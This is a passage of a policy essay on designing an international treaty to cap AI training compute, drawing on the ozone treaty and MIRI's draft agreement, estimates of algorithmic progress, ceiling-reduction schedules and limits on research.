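
| Baseline taken | State A | State B | Combined total | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 10 | 110 | 91% |
| After 1 year | 300 | 60 | 360 | 83% |
| After 2 years | 900 | 360 | 1,260 | 71% |
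| After 3 years | 2,700 | 2,160 | 4,860 | 56% |
| After 4 years | 8,100 | 12,960 | 21,060 | 38% |

Delaying the baseline by one year cuts A's lead from ten times B's compute to five times, and a four-year delay puts B ahead. Equal percentage cuts would preserve the baseline year's ratio for as long as the treaty lasted. A therefore wants the earliest possible baseline year, and B wants a later one.

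If they compromise on the second year, B gets a fairer share, but the combined limit is more than eleven times as high as it would have been at the start. They could avoid this increase by negotiating the total and the shares separately. For example, they might keep today's total of 110 units and divide it in the proportions of the second year, which would give A about 79 units and B about 31. A would then have to cut its use by a fifth immediately, a much more visible concession that would be harder to defend at home.

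A single global ceiling favours the country that is behind. If country B's largest training run is a tenth the size of country A's and grows sixfold a year, B catches up in about 15 months while A stays at the ceiling. This would make it hard to persuade the leading country to accept a freeze. MIRI proposes a much lower ceiling and lists the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks.

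China is an Article 5 party under the Montreal Protocol, so a compute treaty that copied the later dates for developing countries would give extra time to one of the two leading AI powers. Epoch AI counts more than half of known large-scale models as American and a quarter as Chinese, and China's share is growing. These figures count models rather than compute, but they are enough to rule out treating China as a minor user. At fivefold annual growth, even a two-year delay would multiply a country's baseline by 25.

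Governments could instead reserve later deadlines for countries with very little compute. The ozone treaty used consumption per person to decide which countries qualified. A compute agreement would have to use each country's total, because a country that leads in AI development can have low use per person if its population is large. An equal allowance per person would give China about four times as much compute as the United States.

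Any delay for poorer countries would have to be short. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. A ten-year grace period for everyone else would give a third country ample time to catch up, and developers from the restricted countries could rent its data centres. Later dates would be less risky for running existing models than for training new ones. MIRI's draft agreement has no later dates for poorer countries. MIRI suggests instead that they could join in return for access to AI infrastructure.

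### Models already above the ceiling

If governments froze training at the largest past run, every existing model would be within the limit. MIRI sets its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP well below the frontier, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it by mid-2025. MIRI expects the dangerous level to be above today's best models but does not know how far above, and it assumes one or two more years of algorithmic progress before a treaty takes effect.

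People could keep using these models, subject to the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. That limit is 2.5 percent of the original training compute for a model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and about 0.02 percent for Grok 4. On MIRI's rounded estimates, DeepSeek used about ten times the limit to turn DeepSeek-V3 into R1. Companies could therefore make small changes to their old models, but not improvements that need as much compute as that one did.

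The exception for existing models would protect the companies that own them. One company could go on selling a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP while a new competitor could use only a five-hundredth as much. The exception would also encourage developers to train larger models before the treaty took effect. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year for the one or two years before then, the last exempt models would have 5 to 25 times as much training compute as today's largest. Setting the cut-off date in the past would remove this incentive, since models trained after that date would not be exempt.

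MIRI points to two arms treaties that set limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and under the START treaty of 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to phase out more than four thousand warheads. These are good precedents for a low ceiling, but they went further than MIRI's draft because governments had to destroy weapons they already had. Here the draft is closer to the ozone treaty, which left old refrigerators in use.

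An appendix to the draft sketches how governments might reach such an agreement in stages. The United States and China would start by issuing joint declarations and tracking chips. They would then exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential systems and notify each other before major training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP and test ways of verifying it, and in the fourth they would put the agreement into effect. The last two stages cover the research needed to build superintelligence safely and then its introduction. MIRI calls this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

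The sequence contains no freeze at current levels. Developers could keep building larger models throughout the first three stages. If these stages took three years, fivefold annual growth would make the largest run 125 times bigger, and the eventual ban would require a far deeper cut. An interim freeze would prevent this, and the notifications in the second stage would give governments the records they need to set one. The freeze would not achieve MIRI's aim, because it would still permit runs hundreds of times above MIRI's proposed ceiling. But it would require less of governments at first, as the opening freeze on CFCs did.

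### Thresholds tied to the largest run

Some thresholds have no baseline year because they move with the frontier. Epoch AI uses both a fixed threshold and a moving one in its database. It calls a model "large-scale" if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP, and "frontier" if it was among the top five by training compute when it came out, so the compute needed to count as "frontier" rises as models grow.

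Kumar and Manning compared the two approaches for regulators. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that would go into training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the pattern seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their forecasts.

| Threshold | Models above it | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | Total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
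| 10^26 FLOP | Total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| One tenth of the largest run so far | New models each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The medians may be too low because the forecast relies on a database of notable models and misses others. In a separate projection by Epoch AI, the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP also rises quickly, from around 30 at the start of 2027 to more than 200 at the start of 2030.

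A regulator with a fixed number of staff has good reason to prefer the moving threshold, since it could keep up with examining about fifteen new models a year. A model far weaker than models already in wide use also arguably adds little risk. But a model does not become harmless because someone else has trained a larger one. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the moving threshold is 5 × 10^25. After a year of fivefold growth, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10^26, and a developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP without the scrutiny it would have needed a year earlier.

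The moving threshold would fail more directly as a ceiling. If a treaty forbade anyone to exceed the largest training run so far, a developer that broke the rule would raise the limit for everyone. Counting only lawful runs would prevent this, but the limit would then be an ordinary freeze.

The moving threshold would work better for reporting requirements under a fixed ceiling. If the ceiling were 5 × 10^26 FLOP and developers had to report any training run above a tenth of the largest lawful one, the reporting threshold could never exceed 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

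## Measuring how far algorithms reduce the compute needed

A ceiling set in FLOP counts an operation in 2026 the same as one in 2030. The ozone treaty can treat tonnes of CFC-11 this way because a chemical's ozone-depleting potential (ODP) is a physical property whose agreed value governments seldom need to revise. The capability a developer gets from a FLOP depends on training methods and data, which change every year, differ between companies and are often secret.

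### Effective compute as a potency weight

Researchers allow for better methods by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. The result is called effective compute. If efficiency improves by the same factor every year, then

E(t) = C × g^t

where E is effective compute, C is training compute, g is the yearly efficiency factor and t is the number of years since the reference date. With a g of 3, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP counts as 5 × 10^23 in the reference year, 1.5 × 10^24 a year later and 4.5 × 10^24 the year after that. A treaty that limited E to 10^24 would allow this run only at the start.

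Inspectors would multiply a training run's FLOP by g^t, as governments multiply tonnes of a chemical by its ODP, and apply the limit to the result. If every run in a given year had the same weight, this would be equivalent to dividing an ordinary ceiling by g each year. Weights that varied with the training method would have a different effect. A developer still using 2026 methods in 2029 could keep a weight of 1, while one using newer methods would have a higher weight. The treaty would then need a table of methods, like the ozone treaty's table of chemicals, and somebody would have to work out the weight for each method.

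### Estimates from past models

When MIRI explained its proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, it cited a historical value of about 3 for g. The figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of English text. They compared the models by loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word, and started from a known relationship between loss and size:

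loss = A / N^a + B / D^b

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token more effective every year, and estimated the rates of improvement that best fit the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer who can reach the same loss with half the parameters and half the text needs about a quarter of the compute.

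In the researchers' preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, so g is about 2.7. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a g between 1.8 and 6.3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that a later calculation with updated data widened the interval for g to between 1.5 and 64. The central rate implies a 22,000-fold gain over nine years, but the researchers did not observe a 10,000-fold gain in their data.

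Loss does not directly show what a model can do, and benchmarks that do show it soon become too easy. Anson Ho and a different team dealt with this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. If one model has taken tests X and Y and another has taken Y and Z, their results on Y help to link all three tests. The team then related each model's position on the scale to its training compute:

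capability = k × log(training compute) + b

The slope k is the rate at which capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. When b rises over a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(rise in b ÷ k). The researchers estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so g is e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

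The weak point is k, because separating the effect of compute from the effect of better methods required families of models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. The team had enough data for only three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. Two families give values of 5 and 4 for g, while the third gives 20. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50. The researchers were suspicious of the third result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

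MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Scher compared models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each of several score levels, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

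The rates for single levels run from about 2 to 30,000 a year, so neither summary figure is very reliable. Scher's own overall estimate is 20 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. He also checked the trend against two models from the Chinese Qwen family. The second came out about seven and a half months after the first, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks, which implies a rate of about 40 a year.

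Ho reviewed all these studies for Epoch AI and called the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess for g is 10, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The range of 3 to 60 that Barnett cites is a fair summary of the central estimates from past models, but g could fall outside it.

### Experiments and the effect of scale

Another way to measure progress is to train old and new designs side by side. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using small models of up to 29 million parameters. They compared the LSTM, which was common in language models before 2017, with the transformer, which was introduced that year and is the basis of today's language models.

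The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. Most other changes tested, such as new ways of encoding word positions, gave small gains that did not grow with scale.

The researchers then projected these results to about 10^22 FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against training data, accounts for another 3.7-fold gain, and everything else they included accounts for 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these give a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period could be only about 20-fold.

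Their result means that an estimate of g depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then had no further ideas, but had trained larger models every year. Their efficiency would have kept improving relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage increases with scale, but would not have improved relative to the 2018 transformer. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, the same series of models improves by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, a 2026 essay now in its second version, concludes from this work that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. Its author guesses that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018.

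That conclusion depends on long projections. In its review, Epoch AI objects that the experiments stopped about five orders of magnitude short of the scale to which the researchers applied the results, and that the effect of scale might change over that range. Epoch AI also points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

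If the finding holds, though, a limit on training compute could change g, whereas a limit on CFCs does not change the ODP of CFC-11. Gains that grow with the size of the run would stop growing once runs stopped growing. Researchers would also find it harder to recognise an advance like the transformer, because its advantage might look modest in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress. An estimate of g from years when compute was growing fast may therefore be too high for the years after a treaty takes effect.

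Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments to separate the effect of better model designs from that of better data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model design and one public collection of training text, and trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12 over the period, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both, they found a g of 1.57.

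A gain of 1.57 times a year compounds to about 15 times over six years, less than the 44 that 12 × 3.7 would give. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found a combined gain of 7.9, where multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. This is a problem for a treaty with a table of methods, because inspectors could not simply look up the weight of each improvement and multiply the weights together.

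| Study | Evidence | Measure of performance | Central estimate of g | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | About 231 models, 2012–2023 | Loss | About 3 | 1.8–6.3, later widened to 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 179 models, with the effect of compute estimated from 12 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | About 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher | Most compute-efficient models at each score level, 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 16 or 60 | 2–200 around his overall estimate of 20 |
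| Gundlach and colleagues | Small training experiments, projected to 2023 scale | Loss | 2.1 | No yearly range |
| Patel and Han | Small training experiments, 2019–2025 | Ten fairly easy benchmarks | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The narrow range in the last row covers only the measurement error in one set of experiments. Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty to be larger and say their models were too small to show many of the gains.

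### Why the estimates disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* illustrates this with image recognition, where Hernandez and Brown found in 2020 that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had fallen 44-fold. Better algorithms seem to matter little when the target is easy, because early models can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, early models might have needed an enormous amount of compute, so algorithms seem to account for almost all the progress.

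Benchmarks also tend to give higher figures than loss, partly because developers train models for the kinds of task that benchmarks test, and because test questions leak into training data. Scher's index rewards skills such as using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023, so it may make older models look worse than they were. But benchmarks can also capture improvements from post-training, which pre-training loss leaves out. By one estimate, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks, but they also use more compute for each answer.

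Catching up is usually easier than reaching a capability for the first time. The follower knows that the capability is possible and may learn how the leader achieved it, or train on the leader's outputs. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. That would look like a 30-fold gain in efficiency if we counted only DistilBERT's own training run, but distillation does not give a developer the same advantage in building something better than any existing model.

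Ho and colleagues (2025) excluded models known to be distilled for this reason, while Scher included them because developers will use old models to help train new ones. The right choice depends on the treaty's purpose. Governments need the catch-up rate if they want to stop more countries from building a dangerous model that already exists. They need the rate at the frontier if they want to stop anyone from building the first one. The frontier rate is harder to measure because it depends on how older methods would have performed with far more compute than anyone gave them. MIRI's draft mainly aims to prevent the first dangerous model, but it also leaves stronger existing models in use, and developers could learn from them.

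In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Patel and Han found support for this in their experiments on small models, but they suspect that the effect is weaker for large ones, which can absorb more low-quality text without harm. Ho and colleagues (2024) could not separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data. The distinction matters less for a treaty than for research, because a dangerous model is no safer if its developer saved compute by choosing better text. The value of g should therefore include the gain from data.

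A measure of algorithmic progress should not include cheaper hardware. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a small model called nanochat can be trained to match GPT-2 for about $73, whereas OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay attributes a factor of 6 in this 600-fold fall in cost to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to running the chips more efficiently, neither of which reduces the number of operations. That leaves a factor of 40 from better algorithms and data, or about 1.7 times a year. The split is a rough guess by someone who claims no expertise in training models.

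Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, with a 95 percent interval of 3.3 to 45.7. At a g of 3, that is almost two years of progress from one invention. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving on a translation test, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute. A treaty that assumed steady progress could be too strict during several years of slow progress and then too lax after a jump.

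### Who would set the weight

Any of these estimates would be easy to dispute if a country's permitted compute depended on it. Outsiders often have to estimate the training compute of leading models, and a few errors can change the result. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates such as 200 a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models. He found and corrected the errors, but a government that disliked an official value of g could challenge it one model at a time. Parker Whitfill has raised a more basic objection, that Ho's 2024 study assumes all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

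A treaty agency could get better evidence by running its own experiments. Each year it could train models of several sizes with the best methods and data it knew of, and compare them with models trained by a fixed reference method. Gundlach, Patel and their colleagues had to work with very small models, but an agency could afford to test at the level of MIRI's proposed ceiling, where each run would cost around a million dollars.

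Governments could still argue about whether the agency had tuned each method well. Training depends on many settings, such as how far the parameters move at each step, and a method can look poor because nobody has found the right ones. Gundlach and colleagues mention an older training procedure that researchers long considered much worse than its replacement. A later study found only a small difference with the right settings. They accept that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap in their results.

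The parties would also have to agree on what to test. Patel and Han found that training on The Pile, a collection of text that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, gave worse results than training on an older and much smaller collection of web pages. They think this is because their benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The ranking might have been different on a programming test. An agency worried about cyberattacks or automated AI research would want to test those abilities, but models near the ceiling might score close to zero, and the agency would then learn little about efficiency. It would also have to replace its tests as models approached perfect scores or developers trained for the tests, and each replacement could change the measured value of g.

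Secrecy is a harder problem than disagreement. Any country's laboratories can measure how CFC-11 reacts, whereas an agency cannot test a training method that a developer keeps secret. If a developer published a method that halved the compute needed, the official weight would double, which would halve the compute permitted to every developer, including the one that published. If it kept the method secret, it could train a stronger model under the old weight. A single worldwide weight would therefore be too low for developers with the best secret methods, and possibly too high for the rest.

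Inspectors who read the code of large training runs might discover such methods. Under MIRI's draft, the inspectors would be American and Chinese, so companies would be showing their most valuable secrets to a rival government. MIRI expects the inspectors to enforce a list of permitted algorithms, allowing monitored runs to use methods that existed before the agreement and flagging anything newer. This would make compute more like a chemical, because the methods used in lawful runs would stay nearly the same. The problem would then be preventing algorithmic progress rather than measuring it. MIRI acknowledges that it is betting that secret research won't make superintelligence possible with less than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring begins.

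### An agreed conservative value

A treaty can use an agreed value for g without knowing the true one, as long as the agreed value is unlikely to be dangerously low. The ozone treaty already takes this approach in places. It fixes the warming weight for HFC-134a and requires governments to use the top of the range when an ODP is uncertain. MIRI makes a similar argument for a low compute ceiling, comparing the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead but not how far away it is.

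An error in g compounds every year, while the 17-fold uncertainty in the ODP of HCFC-235 stays the same. Ho's interval of 2 to 50 for g is a 25-fold range after one year, a 625-fold range after two and a more than 15,000-fold range after three. If a treaty used the top value, a run of 10^24 FLOP would count as 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If the true rate were 3, the correct figure would be 9 × 10^24, so the treaty would overstate the run by a factor of almost 280. Few governments would accept that for long, especially if their own researchers kept finding lower rates.

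A conservative value is easier to defend if it applies for only a year at a time. The parties might start with a g of 10. If the true figure were 3, the weight would be about three times too high at the end of the year, and if it were 50, the weight would be five times too low. The agency could then reset the weight using its latest experiments, before the error compounded. If g stayed at 10 unless the evidence supported a lower value, governments that wanted larger training runs would have a reason to share what they knew about their developers' methods. They would probably share the least efficient methods first, so the agency would still need its own tests.

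## How fast a compute ceiling would have to fall, and where it would stop

Once the parties have agreed on a value for g, they can calculate how fast the ceiling must fall. Suppose they want the largest lawful training run to have the same effective compute every year. If the ceiling starts at F0 and stands at F(t) after t years, a run at the ceiling has an effective compute of F(t) × g^t. Setting this equal to F0 gives

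F(t) = F0 / g^t

A ceiling that starts at F0 and is divided by g each year falls to a lower figure F1 after log(F0 ÷ F1) ÷ log(g) years. The table starts from MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP and uses four central estimates of g from past models. Its last column gives the time to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins in MIRI's draft.

| g | Cut each year | Ceiling after one year | Time to halve | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP |
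|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 3.3 × 10^23 | 7.6 months | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 83% | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 months | 2.6 years |
| 16 | 94% | 6.3 × 10^22 | 3 months | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 98% | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2 months | 1.1 years |

Each cut is a share of the previous year's ceiling, whereas the ozone schedules list percentages of the baseline. In that form, the schedule for a g of 3 would be 100 percent in the first year, then 33, 11, 3.7 and 1.2 percent.

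The original CFC schedule went from a freeze in July 1989 to 50 percent of the baseline in July 1998, an average cut of about 7 percent a year. If g is 3, a compute ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would fall almost 20,000-fold over nine years, to about 5 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 can perform that many operations in about 14 hours at the speed MIRI assumes.

The tightened CFC schedule is a closer match. In January 1994 it cut the limit for developed countries by 75 percent in one step. The same cut to a compute ceiling would offset about 15 months of algorithmic progress at a g of 3. But developed countries needed only one more CFC cut, to zero, whereas a compute treaty would need another 75 percent cut every 15 months.

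The compute cuts would also achieve less than the CFC cuts did. At a g of 3, a 67 percent annual cut only stops the most capable lawful model from improving. To halve that model's effective compute every year, the parties would have to cut the ceiling to a sixth of the previous year's level.

### The cost of steps and delays

If the ceiling stays the same for n years, the effective compute of the largest lawful run grows by a factor of g^n.

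| Time between cuts | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Six months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 4 | 7.7 |
| One year | 3 | 6 | 16 | 60 |
| Four years | 81 | 1,296 | 65,536 | 13 million |

The parties could avoid this growth by making each cut early. To keep effective compute below 10^24 FLOP for a whole year when g is 3, they would set the ceiling at 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP on the first day. Developers would lose two thirds of their allowance to offset progress that had not happened yet. If the parties changed the ceiling only every four years, the interval between the ozone treaty's assessments, they would have to start at 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, barely above the level where monitoring begins.

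Monthly cuts would have much smaller drawbacks. At a g of 3, each would be about 9 percent, so the ceiling would never be far from the right level. Developers would also have little reason to rush a run through before the next cut, since waiting a month would reduce the run's maximum size by only about 9 percent. The parties could not negotiate every month, but they could agree on the formula once and publish the ceiling for each month in advance.

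Delays add to the gap. An ozone adjustment in the 1990s took at least 14 months from proposal to effect. In 14 months, effective compute at a fixed ceiling would grow 3.6-fold if g is 3 and 25-fold if g is 16. Later cuts of the usual size would only keep pace with new progress, so the parties would need one extra-large cut to close the gap.

### A calendar, an index or discretion

The parties could fix the dates and sizes of the cuts in advance, as the ozone treaty did. They could instead tie each cut to the latest measurement of algorithmic progress, or leave the timing to a council or an official. These arrangements would give similar results while progress was steady, but not if it slowed or jumped.

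The treaty itself might slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models that progress as depending on the compute developers use for experiments and on how much they have already discovered. It represents past discoveries with the term A^(1−β), where A is the efficiency gained so far and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and experimental compute stays constant, efficiency rises by the same amount each year. If A goes from 1 to 3 in the first year, it reaches 9 after four years, compared with 81 if it tripled every year (g = 3). The model treats experimental compute as the only bottleneck, so it would be misleading if AI systems could speed up research without running more experiments.

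A jump is also plausible, since the transformer alone may have brought a 7.2-fold gain. The table compares the three arrangements for a ceiling that starts at 10^24 FLOP and is cut every year. The calendar assumes a g of 3. The index divides the ceiling by the measured g, but each measurement takes a year, so the first cut uses the old value of 3.

| Arrangement | Progress slows to a g of 1.5 | A new method adds a 7.2-fold gain in the first year |
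|---|---|---|
| Fixed calendar | After three years, eight times stricter than necessary | 7.2 times too loose from then on |
| Index | After three years, twice as strict as necessary | 7.2 times too loose for a year, then correct |
| Discretion | Correct if the decision-makers slow the cuts by the right amount | Correct within days if they learn of the method and agree to act, otherwise too loose |

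The index does well here only because the example assumes accurate measurements of progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports very different rates of progress for different accuracy targets. The compute needed to classify 60 percent of images correctly halved every 7.7 months, which is a g of about 3. For 84 percent accuracy the halving time was 5.4 months, a g of 4.7. For 88 percent it was 0.67 months, which would imply a g of almost 250,000. A government could argue for the easy target if it wanted a looser ceiling, or the hard one if it wanted a stricter ceiling. An index would need several targets, chosen before anyone knew the results, and a limit on how much any one measurement could move the ceiling.

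An accurate index would also require a severe cut after a jump. In the example, it would lower the ceiling by 95 percent in one year, and governments might suspend the rule rather than accept that.

Only giving officials discretion over the ceiling would let them deal with a jump immediately. But they would have to know about the new method, and a developer has good reason to keep it secret. Officials would also find it easy to put off a cut in a year with no alarming discovery.

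The best choice is probably a calendar that the parties correct with an index and can override in an emergency. Setting the ceiling too loose is a more serious error than setting it too strict. If it is too strict, developers lose some useful models for a year or two, and the parties can raise it. But under a loose ceiling a developer may train a dangerous model, and Barnett argues that nobody could then verify that every copy was gone. Training already creates many copies on different chips, and the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte. The parties could therefore speed up the cuts after one measurement of faster progress, but require two or three years of slower progress before easing them.

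### From small clusters to personal computers

A falling ceiling limits what developers may lawfully train, but not what someone could train illegally with the same hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two results of better efficiency: a "performance effect", in which the same spending buys a more capable model each year, and an "access effect", in which more people can afford a given capability each year. A falling ceiling offsets the performance effect for developers who obey it, but the access effect continues, so inspectors have to watch more and more people.

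Cheaper hardware adds to the access effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year, on top of a roughly threefold yearly gain from algorithms. Together they reduce the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. At that rate, a model that costs $1 million to train today would cost about $4,300 in four years.

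MIRI calculates that the 16 H100s its draft lets people own without monitoring would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP but only about a week to perform 10^22. The next table shows how long it would be until unmonitored hardware could match today's 10^24 FLOP run. The last row assumes a personal computer a tenth as fast as an H100.

| Hardware and training time | Fall in compute needed | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 | g = 60 |
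|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s for three months | 8-fold | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 9 months | 6 months |
| One H100 for a year | 32-fold | 3.2 years | 1.9 years | 15 months | 10 months |
| A personal computer for a year | 320-fold | 5.3 years | 3.2 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |

These figures consider only speed. A small machine may not have enough memory to train a large model, which would give inspectors more time.

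To keep illegal training as slow as it was at the start, the parties would have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips along with the ceiling. If g is 3, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year and to one after two and a half years. If g is 16, it would fall to one after a year.

Chips would get harder to find each time the limit fell. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says governments could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. It says detection is uncertain at 1,000 chips and would become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the first limit would affect very few individuals. A limit of one chip would affect many small companies and university departments, and below that inspectors would have to check gaming computers. MIRI doubts that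 governments could monitor consumer computers and considers it morally undesirable to try.

Distributed training could bring this point closer. If developers learn to train one model across many small clusters connected over the internet, each cluster could stay within the limit while together they exceeded the ceiling. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but warns that a competent group might disguise those patterns.

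The lowest workable ceiling depends on what inspectors can find. A treaty ceiling of 10^20 FLOP would be hard to enforce, because a single H100 could exceed it in just over a day.

### Limits on research

MIRI concludes that a treaty has to slow algorithmic progress itself. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, governments would at least be able to anticipate the problem. A sudden advance might give little warning, and AI that did not rely on today's training methods might need far less compute from the start.

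The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs. It also covers distributed training methods and the design of faster AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted work governments must ban and which they need only monitor.

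Scher (2026) informally estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a ban would reduce total effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, a figure he calls speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a g of 3 would become 3^0.1, or about 1.12, at 10 percent of the effort. The ceiling would then have to fall about 10 percent a year and would take 42 years to reach 10^22 FLOP. With a starting g of 60, it would take 11 years. Progress might fall by less than effort does, especially if the most capable people were the ones who continued, but even a partly effective ban could let a compute treaty last decades instead of a few years.

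The main practical objection is that research is easy to hide. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of those methods with less than the computing capacity of eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. MIRI's draft would let people own twice that many chips without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters.

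Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. MIRI's list of permitted algorithms would also make it hard for a secret project to use a discovery on monitored hardware. The list would not help if the project also had a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Of the 28 measures he reviews, he expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be best at finding covert projects. He estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

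That number would matter less if AI systems did the research. Software can be copied at will, and small models can run on consumer hardware. Scher expects AI systems to do much, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. Governments would then have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, as well as which new models people train.

Another objection concerns freedom. Scher's list includes searches, interviews, lie detectors and software that records researchers' work. He warns that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. MIRI accepts that its plan could help authoritarian governments but argues that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater danger. That reply will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is fairly close, because the others would be accepting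 real surveillance to prevent a danger they consider remote.

Secret science has precedents, though they are not entirely reassuring. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out independently. In 1979 the American government sued to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates free speech. AI research is also much more open than weapons research was, and its results are useful to far more people.

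Research limits could also delay the safety research that would eventually let governments lift the treaty. That research often requires training models and trying new methods on them, and an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful. A regulator would have to allow some of this work without letting developers relabel other research as safety research.

Despite these objections, a treaty meant to last more than a few years probably needs some research limits. Barnett thinks they become necessary if governments want to restrain AI for more than a few months. A treaty meant only to delay AI development by a year or two could rely on a falling ceiling alone, which would avoid most of the intrusion that research limits involve.

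### Raising the ceiling

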